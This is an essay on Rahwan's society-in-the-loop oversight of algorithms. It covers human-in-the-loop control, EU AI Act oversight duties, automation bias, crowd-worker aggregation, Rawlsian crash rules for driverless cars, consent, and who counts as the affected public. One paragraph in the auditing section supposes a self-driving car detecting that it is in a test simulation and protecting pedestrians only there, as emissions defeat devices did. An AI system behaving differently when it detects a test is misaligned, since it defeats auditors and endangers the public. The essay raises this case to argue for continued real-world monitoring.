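# Society-in-the-loop oversight of algorithms and the use of crowd workers to approximate it

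## Human oversight of algorithms and paid crowd work

Society-in-the-loop is a proposal for overseeing algorithms whose decisions affect a whole society, such as those that score borrowers, select news or steer cars. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) argued that such algorithms should be governed by the values of all the groups they affect, not only by the person who operates them. The proposal extends human-in-the-loop control, in which a person monitors an automated system and can correct or override it. Because a whole society cannot inspect an algorithm, some researchers pay people online to judge algorithms in its place. This method borrows from microtask crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people online to do short tasks that need no special training.

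### From supervisory control to machine learning

Engineers developed the human-in-the-loop arrangement, which they called supervisory control, decades before machine learning became common. As Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, defined it, a computer runs a control loop by itself, repeatedly sensing the state of a process and acting on it, while one or more human operators continually receive information from the computer and occasionally reprogram it. On an airliner, for example, the pilot sets a heading and an altitude, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the pilot watches the instruments and takes over when something looks wrong.

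Interface designers later built systems that determine when to request human input. In machine learning, people often have a more modest role, such as labelling pictures from which a vision algorithm learns. People who mark an email as spam also correct a filter, usually without thinking of it as supervision. Rahwan also describes a crisis-counselling system in which an algorithm classifies callers' messages and displays the results to a counsellor, who can see much more of what the system is doing than the email user can. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) sets out lawyers' distinction between a person "in" the loop, who takes part in every decision, and a person "on" the loop, who watches the system's overall operation. Human-in-the-loop in the broad sense covers both.

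Most of these arrangements use people to make a system more accurate. Rahwan is interested in using them to regulate it, so he gives the human two jobs, the first of which is to catch errors. Suppose a bank clerk enters an applicant's age as 14 when she is 41, and the scoring algorithm refuses her credit because it classifies her as a minor. The algorithm is working as designed and has no data that would reveal the mistake, but a loan officer who glances at her photograph can see it and reverse the refusal.

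The loan officer's other job is to be accountable. If the bank wrongly refuses the applicant, somebody should bear the consequences, and a person who expects to bear them has a reason to prevent the mistake. Rahwan sees no alternative to holding a person accountable until someone finds a way to punish algorithms. But the person blamed may have had little control. Laux used Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in a February 2026 podcast of the Oxford Internet Institute. The overseer absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision, and the technology escapes blame. Laux's example was the two crashes of Boeing airliners in which people first blamed the pilots, though an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

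Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the human in the loop more to do. They count eight roles, which AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), an account by two Dutch doctoral researchers, lists in full. Some of these roles would help our applicant, such as treating her with dignity or slowing the process down enough for someone to think. Others would do nothing for her, such as preserving a job or signaling that some kind of regulatory work has taken place.

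### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers (roughly, the developers) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

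Under the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, decide against using the system at all, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

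*Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the credit example, the software company has to build in a way to override the score, and the bank has to appoint a loan officer who is able and allowed to use it. The bank must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision. Neither article gives applicants any part in the oversight.

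These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were both running late. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

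The missing standards matter because the Act leaves so much to them. Laux observed that the draft demanded effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it, and the final wording has the same gap. He said in the 2026 podcast that the international standards body ISO was far from finishing its own standard on human oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says American policymakers are also turning to human oversight, and points to the White House's national policy framework and new state laws on human review.

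### How well people perform the task

In the best-known critique of such rules, the policy scholar Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also found that, because the policies rely on it anyway, human oversight legitimizes faulty algorithms, gives the public a false sense of security, and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

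Automation bias is a large part of the first flaw. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices privacy within the EU's own institutions, gathered cases of it in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed its recommendation. People also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. Laux notes that the evidence on both biases is still disputed.

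Some overseers fail because they have no power. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

In the largest recent test, which concerned discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending decisions to make, with advice from either a fair AI system or a generic, discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. They took the advice in about 55% of cases, and were more likely to take it when it suited their own preferences, especially for candidates who resembled them. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission unit that reported on the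 project, at first described the overseers as having "largely ignored" the AI. They seem to have relied on their own biased judgement rather than deferring blindly to the system, so warning them about automation bias would do little. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

There is also evidence on the other side. Green himself cites staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect, and who overrode many of the incorrect scores. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reported an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness led people working with an AI system to decide more fairly. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a rough measure because it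 also counts agreement with good advice.

I put more weight on the Allegheny evidence than on any single experiment because it comes from a working office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively is therefore probably too strong as a general rule. His weaker claim, that nobody should assume they can without testing it, seems sound, and his remedy follows from it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win democratic approval for both.

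### How paid crowd work operates

Data labelling, the simplest kind of human-in-the-loop machine learning, made paid crowd work familiar to computer scientists. Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace in 2005 for small jobs that computers then did badly. The researchers who built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, hired workers there to check what each picture showed. Prolific began in Oxford in 2014 as a source of participants for academic surveys and experiments, and later also took on work for AI developers. These two platforms supplied many of the crowd workers in research on public attitudes to algorithms.

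Crowd work platforms operate in much the same way. A requester, such as a company or researcher, splits a job into short tasks and writes instructions for them. The requester also sets a price per task, a time limit, and the number of people who should answer each item. Eligible workers decide whether the pay is worth the time, and those who accept the task submit their answers. The requester then approves or rejects the work, and the platform passes on the payment and charges a commission. A worker whose answers are rejected can lose more than the fee, because a rejection also lowers the approval rate that other requesters look at.

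That approval rate is one of several filters. A requester can restrict a task to people in a given country or age group, or to those who have passed a short qualifying test. The requester can also include questions with known answers, or attention checks such as an instruction buried in a paragraph to tick the third box. Both catch people who click at random, but they are less effective against workers who paste the questions into a chatbot, since language models can now pass ordinary attention checks.

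Requesters seldom trust one answer. They usually collect several for each item and combine them, most simply by majority vote. Suppose each worker labels a photograph correctly with probability 0.7, and the workers' mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

With 25 workers, the probability that the majority is correct rises to about 0.98. Much of the method's appeal is that it can combine cheap, fallible answers into a reliable one. However, this depends heavily on workers making their errors independently. If the photograph is misleading and most people make the same mistake, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more certain.

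A more refined method goes back to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene were trying to reconcile clinicians' conflicting assessments. It starts from the majority answers and scores each worker against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the workers who scored well, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The requester gets estimates of the right answers and of each worker's reliability.

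Both methods assume that a right answer exists, which is reasonable when workers label photographs of dogs but less so when they judge fairness. If a requester asks a hundred people whether a bank may fairly refuse credit because of an applicant's postcode, and sixty say yes and forty say no, a majority vote returns "yes" and treats the forty other answers as noise. The refined method may also rate those forty people as unreliable workers, even though they only disagreed with the majority.

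### When the affected groups disagree

The loan officer faces the same difficulty. The applicant's birth certificate settles whether she is 14 or 41, and everyone, including the bank, wants the age on file to be correct. Rahwan argues that human-in-the-loop control suits uncontested goals like this one, or like landing an aeroplane safely. But the bank also has to decide where to set the cut-off for its scores, and the officer can't settle that by checking a document. A single cut-off may turn away a larger share of young people, whose credit histories are short. A lower cut-off for young people would let more of them borrow, but if more of those loans went bad, other customers might pay higher interest rates.

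The law also doesn't give the overseer a clear standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses hiring software whose provider has chosen a statistical measure of fairness. The employer's overseer has to protect candidates' fundamental rights, so they must look to EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The provider, the employer, the legislature and the courts may each hold a different standard of fairness, which makes it hard even to tell whether the software has unduly influenced the overseer. Neither more training nor a better stop button would remove this difficulty. When the people an algorithm affects want different things from it, somebody has to decide whose values count, and a lone overseer has no particular claim to make that decision for them.

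## The algorithmic social contract

Rahwan proposes that the groups an algorithm affects should decide together whose values count. He calls their agreement the algorithmic social contract. It covers which values the algorithm serves, who benefits and who bears the burdens. Society-in-the-loop is the wider arrangement in which those groups negotiate the terms, engineers build them into the system, and someone keeps checking that the system complies with them.

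### Two essays from 2016

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described society-in-the-loop oversight in a June 2016 essay and credited the phrase "society in the loop" to Rahwan, who worked there. Rahwan and his colleagues had just published a study in *Science* that asked people online what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Ito thought engineers might use such answers to train machines to behave in ways society would consider ethical.

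Ito's main example was the courtroom. At a meeting of technologists, philosophers and clergy, he and some others suggested handing bail and parole decisions to machines, which might be more accurate than judges. A philosopher and several of the clergy replied that it mattered more for the judge to be human than for the answer to be correct. One compromise was to keep a human judge in the loop. Ito doubted this would work, since a judge might overrule the machine wrongly or grow complacent and stop checking its decisions. The alternative was for the public to train, test and audit the machine until people felt that it fairly represented their differing values.

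Ito also hoped the idea would help car makers. If the public had enough say over how a self-driving car behaved, it might accept responsibility for the damage the car did, and manufacturers would escape some of their product liability. I think this is the weakest part of the essay, because manufacturers would have less reason to prevent crashes and society as a whole would become the crumple zone that Laux warned about. Ito did end by arguing that we should redistribute the power that comes with AI, "not just figure out ways to train it to appear ethical".

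Rahwan's own essay followed in August. In the extract that the P2P Foundation reprinted as *Algorithmic Social Contract = Social contract between humans and governance algorithms*, he wrote of embedding the "judgment" of society in algorithms. In the full paper, which he finished in July 2017 and published in a journal in 2018, he changed this to "values". The new word fits the proposal better, since millions of people can't be expected to judge each loan application. Rahwan compares society-in-the-loop to public comment on laws and regulations, which is far slower than an operator watching a screen.

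### What the contract adds to the loop

The paper summarizes the proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract". HITL is human-in-the-loop control, and the social contract is an idea from political philosophy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a powerful central ruler is justified because strangers can cooperate only if someone enforces their agreements. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and their successors revised the theory so that the ruler also had obligations to the ruled.

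Rahwan thinks some algorithms now hold comparable power, whether or not a government operates them. His examples are systems that steer millions of cars, filter the news that millions of voters read, or allocate work and resources across an economy. Citizens of a democracy can make demands of their government through elections, opinion polls, civil society and the press, and they can replace the people in charge. He wants the public to have similar ways to influence the algorithms that govern parts of its life. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Iyad Rahwan*, he described politics, the public sphere and constitutional rights as ways of negotiating society's "utility function", the economist's term for a numerical ranking of outcomes.

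Under the contract, society would have to agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another. Notions of fairness can conflict even when an algorithm's predictions are perfect. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply to the bank for loans, and 50 of the younger and 80 of the older applicants would repay. If the bank identified these people perfectly and lent only to them, it would approve 50% of the younger applicants and 80% of the older ones. To approve equal shares, it would have to refuse older people who would repay or lend to younger people who would not.

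Society would also have to agree on who gets which benefits and who bears which burdens. For example, driverless cars may make roads safer, but the gain could go mostly to passengers or mostly to pedestrians. In Rahwan's military example, society would have to decide how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare.

These agreements separate the proposal from ordinary control engineering. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats the governance of AI as a control problem, in which a system's outputs change people's behaviour, their behaviour changes the system's later inputs, and the governors have to monitor the whole circuit. This describes the loop well, but someone still has to choose the goal, just as someone has to set the temperature on a thermostat. Rahwan made much the same point about the publisher Tim O'Reilly's approach to "algorithmic regulation",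 which starts from a deep understanding of the desired outcome and then measures and adjusts. Rahwan accepted the approach but thought that identifying and negotiating the outcome was itself a hard problem.

### Stating values in a form engineers can use

Rahwan names three gaps between present practice and society-in-the-loop. One is a cultural divide. Lawyers, ethicists and media scholars are good at spotting how a system might violate a right or a moral principle, but they can't always say what they want precisely enough for an engineer to build it. "Treat applicants fairly", for example, is too vague to program, as the bank's two ways of dividing its loans show.

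Rahwan suggests several tools for closing this gap. Value-sensitive design is a family of methods for considering human values while designing a technology, rather than after its release. Crowdsourcing can put trade-offs to large numbers of people, as in the Moral Machine, an online survey with which Rahwan and his colleagues had by then collected more than 30 million decisions about driverless cars. Researchers can also run automated sentiment analysis on social media to measure how angry people are when an AI system violates a norm.

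These methods can inform a negotiation but can't replace it. Sentiment analysis in particular covers only people who post, and people angry about a refused loan don't reveal in their posts what they would give up to have the rule changed. Rahwan acknowledges the methods' limits and accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's point that lay people cannot master every question of policy.

### Measuring and dividing the risk

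Another gap concerns harm to people who had no part in a decision, which economists call a negative externality. A car maker may protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians because passengers are its customers. Somebody has to measure the extra risk to pedestrians and then negotiate how much is acceptable.

Regulators already balance safety against usefulness when they set a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every crash but make driving useless, so they look for a balance the public will tolerate and revise it as they learn. Software is harder to regulate than speed because it involves many more design choices, and the harm may come at the end of a long causal chain. A system that learns from experience can also change the balance between passengers' and pedestrians' safety without its programmers intending it.

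Most of Rahwan's tools for this gap deal with the negotiation. One is computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a decision and how to divide resources fairly. Computers can run its methods, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what those methods can achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the theorem and related results cast doubt on any claim that one way of combining preferences is uniquely rational.

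The other tool is a rule for crashes that the philosopher Derek Leben proposed in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It builds on John Rawls's idea of choosing society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who you will be. In Leben's version, you don't know whether you will be the passenger or the pedestrian. Like Rawls, he assumes that a self-interested person in that position would choose by "maximin", which means making the worst outcome as good as possible.

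The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action, then takes the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest, continuing until the tie breaks. If the actions remain tied to the end, it chooses between them at random.

Leben's rule applies to a car in the moment before a crash, but the same reasoning can compare whole designs. Suppose a city has 100,000 passengers and 100,000 pedestrians, none of them in both groups, and a manufacturer can choose between two designs with these yearly results:

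| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger deaths | 10 | 4 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 10 | 12 |
| Total deaths | 20 | 16 |
| Deaths in the worse-off group | 10 | 12 |

A manufacturer that wants to minimise total deaths chooses B, because it results in 16 deaths a year rather than 20. Under maximin it chooses A, despite the four extra deaths a year, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 10 in 100,000 rather than 12.

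The equal size of the groups matters because Leben compares each person's chances, not the number of deaths in each group. If the city had 300,000 pedestrians and the same numbers of deaths, a pedestrian's risk under B would be 4 in 100,000, the same as a passenger's. Passengers would still face 10 in 100,000 under A, so maximin would now favour B.

The rule can require a much larger sacrifice. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance, and anyone out of the car's path has a 99% chance. Maximin makes the car brake because the lowest chance of survival is then 5% rather than 1%, although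 the expected number of deaths is about 3.8 instead of 1.0. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve. Leben replies that any moral rule produces some counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. That is probably true, but a rule that accepts nearly three more expected deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points needs a stronger defence.

There is also a dispute about whether anyone behind the veil would choose maximin. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) argues that people who thought they had an equal chance of being anyone would do best to maximise average well-being. In the first version of the city, such a person's risk of death is 10 in 100,000 under A and 8 in 100,000 under B, so they would choose B. Rawls's defenders reply that people behind the veil can't assign such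 odds. That reply is harder to defend for cars than for a whole society, because a city can count its passengers and pedestrians.

The economist John Harsanyi had attacked maximin decades earlier, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. Because the plane might crash, a strict follower of maximin has to take the dull job, however small the risk, but few people make decisions this way.

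Both rules also leave out who created the danger. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people who choose a risky activity should, other things being equal, bear more of the resulting harm than bystanders. A self-driving car should therefore place the higher risk on its user by default. A design C that kills 12 passengers and 4 pedestrians would tie with B on total deaths and on the worst individual risk. Under Leben's procedure, a coin toss would decide between them, but Kauppinen would prefer C. His principle can also favour the passenger. If three students run into the road without looking, he thinks a driver shouldn't swerve and endanger one person on the footpath to save them.

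A vote would not settle the choice between A and B either. If everyone voted for their own safety, the passengers would choose B, the pedestrians would choose A, and the vote would tie. It would also give equal weight to a passenger whose yearly risk falls by 6 in 100,000 and a pedestrian whose risk rises by 2 in 100,000. The negotiators can use philosophy and social choice theory to set out the options clearly, with the reasons for each, but they still have to choose one.

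### Checking that the system complies

If they agree on A, someone still has to check whether the cars on the road divide the risk that way. Engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that ethicists and lawyers can assess. Rahwan points out that a technology can also change the values by which society judges it, as smartphones changed what people expect of privacy.

His proposals for checking algorithms all rely on observing what they do. He thinks reading a machine-learning system's source code reveals little, because problems such as discrimination often arise from the combination of the code and the data. We judge people by their conduct without inspecting their neurons, and he would treat algorithms the same way. Journalists and academics had already begun checking algorithms like this. For example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names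 common among African Americans brought up advertisements that hinted at an arrest record.

Rahwan also imagines professional algorithm auditors. An auditor could send a hiring system sample applications that differ only in some irrelevant detail, or run a car's software through simulated traffic to measure the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. He takes up Amitai and Oren Etzioni's proposal for "oversight programs" that monitor AI systems in operation. He suggests one that would track a news filter's bias and raise an alarm when the bias passed a set threshold.

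A serious weakness of auditing in a simulation is that a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Rahwan compares this to the "defeat devices" that let cars pass formal emissions tests and then disabled or interfered with the emissions controls on the road. A self-driving car could detect that it was meeting far more ethical dilemmas than occur on a normal street, infer that it was in a simulation, and protect pedestrians only there. He concludes that certification before sale is not enough and that auditors must keep monitoring systems under real conditions.

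If the manufacturer secretly installed B, pedestrian deaths in our city would rise only from 10 to 12 a year, which could easily happen by chance. The fall in passenger deaths from 10 to 4 would be easier to notice, but few people would complain about it. Auditors would need several years of data, or records of near misses, to be confident that the manufacturer had broken the agreement.

### Whether anyone has agreed to the terms

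A contract normally binds people because they agreed to it, but nobody has agreed to the algorithmic social contract. A loan applicant may tick a box to accept the bank's conditions, but she can't negotiate them and may have no other lender. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a paper on the related idea of a "digital social contract" for personal data, calls for consent that is "meaningful rather than nominal", and the applicant's ticked box is a fair example of nominal consent. The pedestrian hasn't agreed to anything, and she has no practical way to refuse, so it is hard to treat her walking outdoors as tacit consent.

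Surveys don't provide the consent that a social contract requires. Someone who tells the Moral Machine that a car should spare pedestrians has expressed an opinion but hasn't authorised anyone to act on it. A majority of respondents also can't consent on behalf of the minority unless everyone has already accepted a procedure that gives the majority this power. Elections rest on such a procedure, which online questionnaires lack.

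Leben avoids the need for a signature by asking what people would agree to behind the veil of ignorance. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the standard objection to this approach in 1975, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose the manufacturer tells an injured pedestrian that she would have accepted design A if asked in advance. She can answer that nobody asked her. Any good reasons she would have had for accepting the design may justify it, but on Dworkin's view her imaginary agreement adds nothing to them.

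Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends a more limited role for hypothetical consent. She accepts that it doesn't bind anyone as a promise would, and argues that most of its advocates never thought it did. They use it to justify principles in a society whose members disagree about morality and share no single doctrine to appeal to. In such a society, working out what suitably rational and impartial people would choose is itself the argument for a principle. Whether people have a duty to obey the principle and whether the state may enforce it are separate questions.

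I find Stark's reply convincing, but it considerably limits what the algorithmic social contract can justify. The veil of ignorance might help a legislature defend a rule about crashes, but it can't show that the pedestrian accepted her risk or give a private company the authority to impose that risk on her. It also doesn't yield a single rule, since Leben and Harsanyi both reason from behind a veil and reach different ones.

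Rahwan's tools can also conflict with one another. Surveys and social choice start from what people actually want, including their disagreements, whereas the veil of ignorance produces agreement by removing the knowledge that divides people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no prominent contract theorist thinks a survey of people's actual attitudes could settle what is justified. It also reports the philosopher Gerald Gaus's complaint that theorists reach a definite answer only by abstracting away the pluralism they set out to deal with. If survey respondents favour one option and people behind the veil would choose another, Rahwan's paper gives no rule for deciding between them.

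Actual bargaining would at least involve real people, but its results depend on what each side can do if the talks fail. If a bank and its applicants can't agree, the bank carries on lending as before and the applicants go without credit. Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice because it rewards whoever can make the better threat.

### Who enforces the terms

Private companies are a good test of Hobbes's claim that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Suppose the public has agreed on A and one manufacturer wants to honour the agreement, but its rival sells B and can truthfully advertise both a lower risk to the buyer and fewer deaths overall. The first manufacturer will probably lose customers. Pedestrians can't punish the rival by taking their business elsewhere, because they aren't its customers, and citizens can't vote out its chief executive.

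Rahwan proposes government regulation together with industry standards that reflect public expectations, with oversight of both. This seems right, since only a rule that binds every manufacturer protects the honest ones. But he doesn't design the regulator, set the penalties or explain how it would get access to a company's records. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on society-in-the-loop, which lists his paper, over-regulating adaptive systems may also backfire.

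*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance that examines six policy instruments from North Carolina, asks who is affected, what harm someone is tracking, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. Rahwan says a lot about identifying the affected groups and measuring the harm, but much less about where the pedestrian could complain or who could order the manufacturer to change its software. Existing law covers part of this gap, but the AI Act's oversight duties leave out the people affected.

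Some writers doubt that regulation is the best way to enforce such a contract. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* warns that institutions meant to correct an imbalance of power operate within that imbalance, and favours systems that their members govern as a commons. That might work for personal data, which people can pool and withhold, but it's less obvious how pedestrians could govern a car company this way.

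### Looser uses of the terms

*AgentCity* (2026) offers a neater solution to enforcement, but its "computational social contract" is for economies of autonomous software agents. Smart contracts, which are programs that execute automatically on a blockchain, enforce the rules, so the agents need no sovereign to punish cheats. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also draws on social contract theory, to explain why a crowd of agents becomes a society only when a platform gives them shared rules and a way to resolve disputes. In both papers the rules govern how programs deal with one another, whereas Rahwan's contract is an agreement among people about what a program may do to them.

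*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) comes closer, since its "digital social contract" would involve workers, marginalised communities and experts in designing and overseeing AI. For high-stakes decisions, however, it leaves the final choice and the moral liability with a single human in the loop, like the loan officer discussed earlier.

The term "society-in-the-loop" is now used more loosely. In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) apply it to the user experience of AI in organisations, meaning everything that shapes how staff work with a system, including its error rate, the workflow around it, and the organisation's limits and legal obligations. They drew 269 separate insights from interviews and focus groups in universities, police agencies, detention facilities and shops, and built a video surveillance system that flags unusual behaviour. An authorised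 user watches each flagged clip and marks whether the flag was correct. Once one person has answered, the clip disappears from everyone else's queue.

This is useful research on human-in-the-loop design. In a test on footage with 40 real events, the system raised 41 alerts, of which 11 were false, and the authors show how such errors tire the people who review them. They propose evaluating systems by accuracy, response time, time to adapt to a new site, and users' trust. Under Rahwan's definition, they would also have to ask the people on camera which behaviour the system may flag, how many false alarms are acceptable, and what happens to a shopper it wrongly flags.

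## Why a whole society cannot take part

Asking a whole society about every algorithm that affects it is much harder than asking a shop's regular customers what its cameras may flag. Researchers who recruit crowd workers as a substitute call full society-in-the-loop "a noble but impractical goal" because, they say, nobody could ever involve an entire society in oversight. People lack the time to inspect every system and the expertise to understand it. It is also unclear who belongs to the society in question, its members disagree, and companies keep their systems private.

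### Time

In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (2019), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the 11 inputs of one model, which took each worker 23.7 minutes on average. At that rate, a citizen would need 395 hours, or almost ten 40-hour weeks, to judge 1,000 systems. A country with 50 million adults would need about 20 billion hours.

Workers spent some of the 23.7 minutes on group discussion. Those who judged the inputs on their own took 19.5 minutes, which would reduce each citizen's total to 325 hours. But they considered only which facts the model should use, and a proper inspection would also cover how the model used them. Developers also keep changing their systems, so citizens would have to repeat their inspections.

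Citizens could divide the work, though. If 1,000 randomly chosen adults judged each of the 1,000 systems, the country would need a million judgements instead of 50 billion. If nobody served twice, one adult in 50 would spend 23.7 minutes on one system. If everyone chosen took part, the sample's answer to a yes-or-no question would usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population's. So although citizens don't have time to inspect every system individually, lack of time doesn't rule out inspection by random samples of them.

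### Expertise

Even with more time, nobody could be well informed about every question. This applies to experts too, since a doctor has no special insight into monetary policy. In *The Phantom Public*, a book of the 1920s, Walter Lippmann warned against relying on public opinion to direct policy. "It does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle", he wrote, in a passage that Rahwan quotes. Lippmann gave the public the narrower job of checking how rulers used their power. Experts, commentators and journalists who disagreed with one another would explain the issues in terms that lay people could follow.

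Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this argument but thinks Lippmann missed that the public also shapes moral values and norms. Experts can influence those values by supplying facts, for example about how exercise affects health or how recycling affects the environment, but they can't dictate what people should value. Rahwan wants the public's values to influence the measures by which society judges both experts and algorithms. A statistician can tell the bank how many younger and older applicants each cut-off would turn away, but she can't determine from her training which result is fair.

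This is a good reply, although facts and values are harder to separate in practice than it suggests. In the driverless city, an expert who reported only total deaths would make design B look better. Someone who also saw the figures for each group would learn that B puts pedestrians at greater risk, and might change her mind. The public depends on experts for such facts, and an expert's choice of what to count reflects a view about what matters. That is a reason to hear from experts who disagree, as Lippmann wanted, but not to leave the values to them.

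### Which society

Many algorithms also operate across borders. A Portuguese bank might buy its credit scores from an American company that developed them with data from a dozen countries, and it is not obvious whose values those scores should reflect. This is an example of what political theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should have a say in a collective decision.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed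 to take part in American elections because the results affected them so deeply.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the kind of conclusion that troubled Dahl. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin restates his view that a vote should go to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He includes possible decisions because, if only the people affected by the actual decision could vote, someone would have to know the result before deciding who could vote. The bank's present rule may affect only its applicants, but a different electorate might have asked whether the bank should lend abroad. If all possible questions count, nearly everyone in the world has a claim to vote on almost any decision.

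Goodin thinks it does no harm to include people with nothing at stake, because if people vote purely according to their interests, those without any will vote at random and not change the result. It is doubtful that people would vote this way on algorithms, since they often have firm opinions about systems that will never affect them. Goodin admits that a worldwide electorate faces serious obstacles, including sovereign states, language barriers and people's limited sympathy for strangers. Future generations can't vote at all, so somebody would have to act for them as a guardian does for a child.

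The main alternative is to accept existing communities as they are and apply democracy only inside them. Goodin rejects this because it would mean that campaigners for women's votes had no democratic argument, only an argument about who belonged to the community. Goodin's later essay *Proximity Principle, Adieu* explains why national borders once seemed a reasonable limit on who should take part. People usually had more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with those nearby than with those far away. In a closed country such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, the people affected by the government, the people subject to its laws and the people living nearby were much the same. These groups now differ in most countries, and they differ even more in the case of our bank's credit scores.

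Goodin's critics think his version of the principle is too broad to be useful. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his is the only coherent reading, but objects that a principle which includes everyone can't be used to draw boundaries, as it was meant to be. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower rule. A state's electorate would be the people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This seems easier to apply, because a regulator can list the foreseeable effects of a rule on lending. However, it was designed for states, and private companies make many of the decisions about algorithms.

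Several theorists whom Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies. Fung and Gray also point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example through a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders. A foreign borrower could influence a scoring company in these ways without joining a world electorate. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* similarly treats the principle as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, and leaves the design of institutions to others.

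Using a smaller group doesn't avoid the boundary problem, which is the question of who should have a say. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) starts from the premise that AI affects everyone and still addresses this question. A researcher who recruits crowd workers also has to answer it when she decides which countries they should come from.

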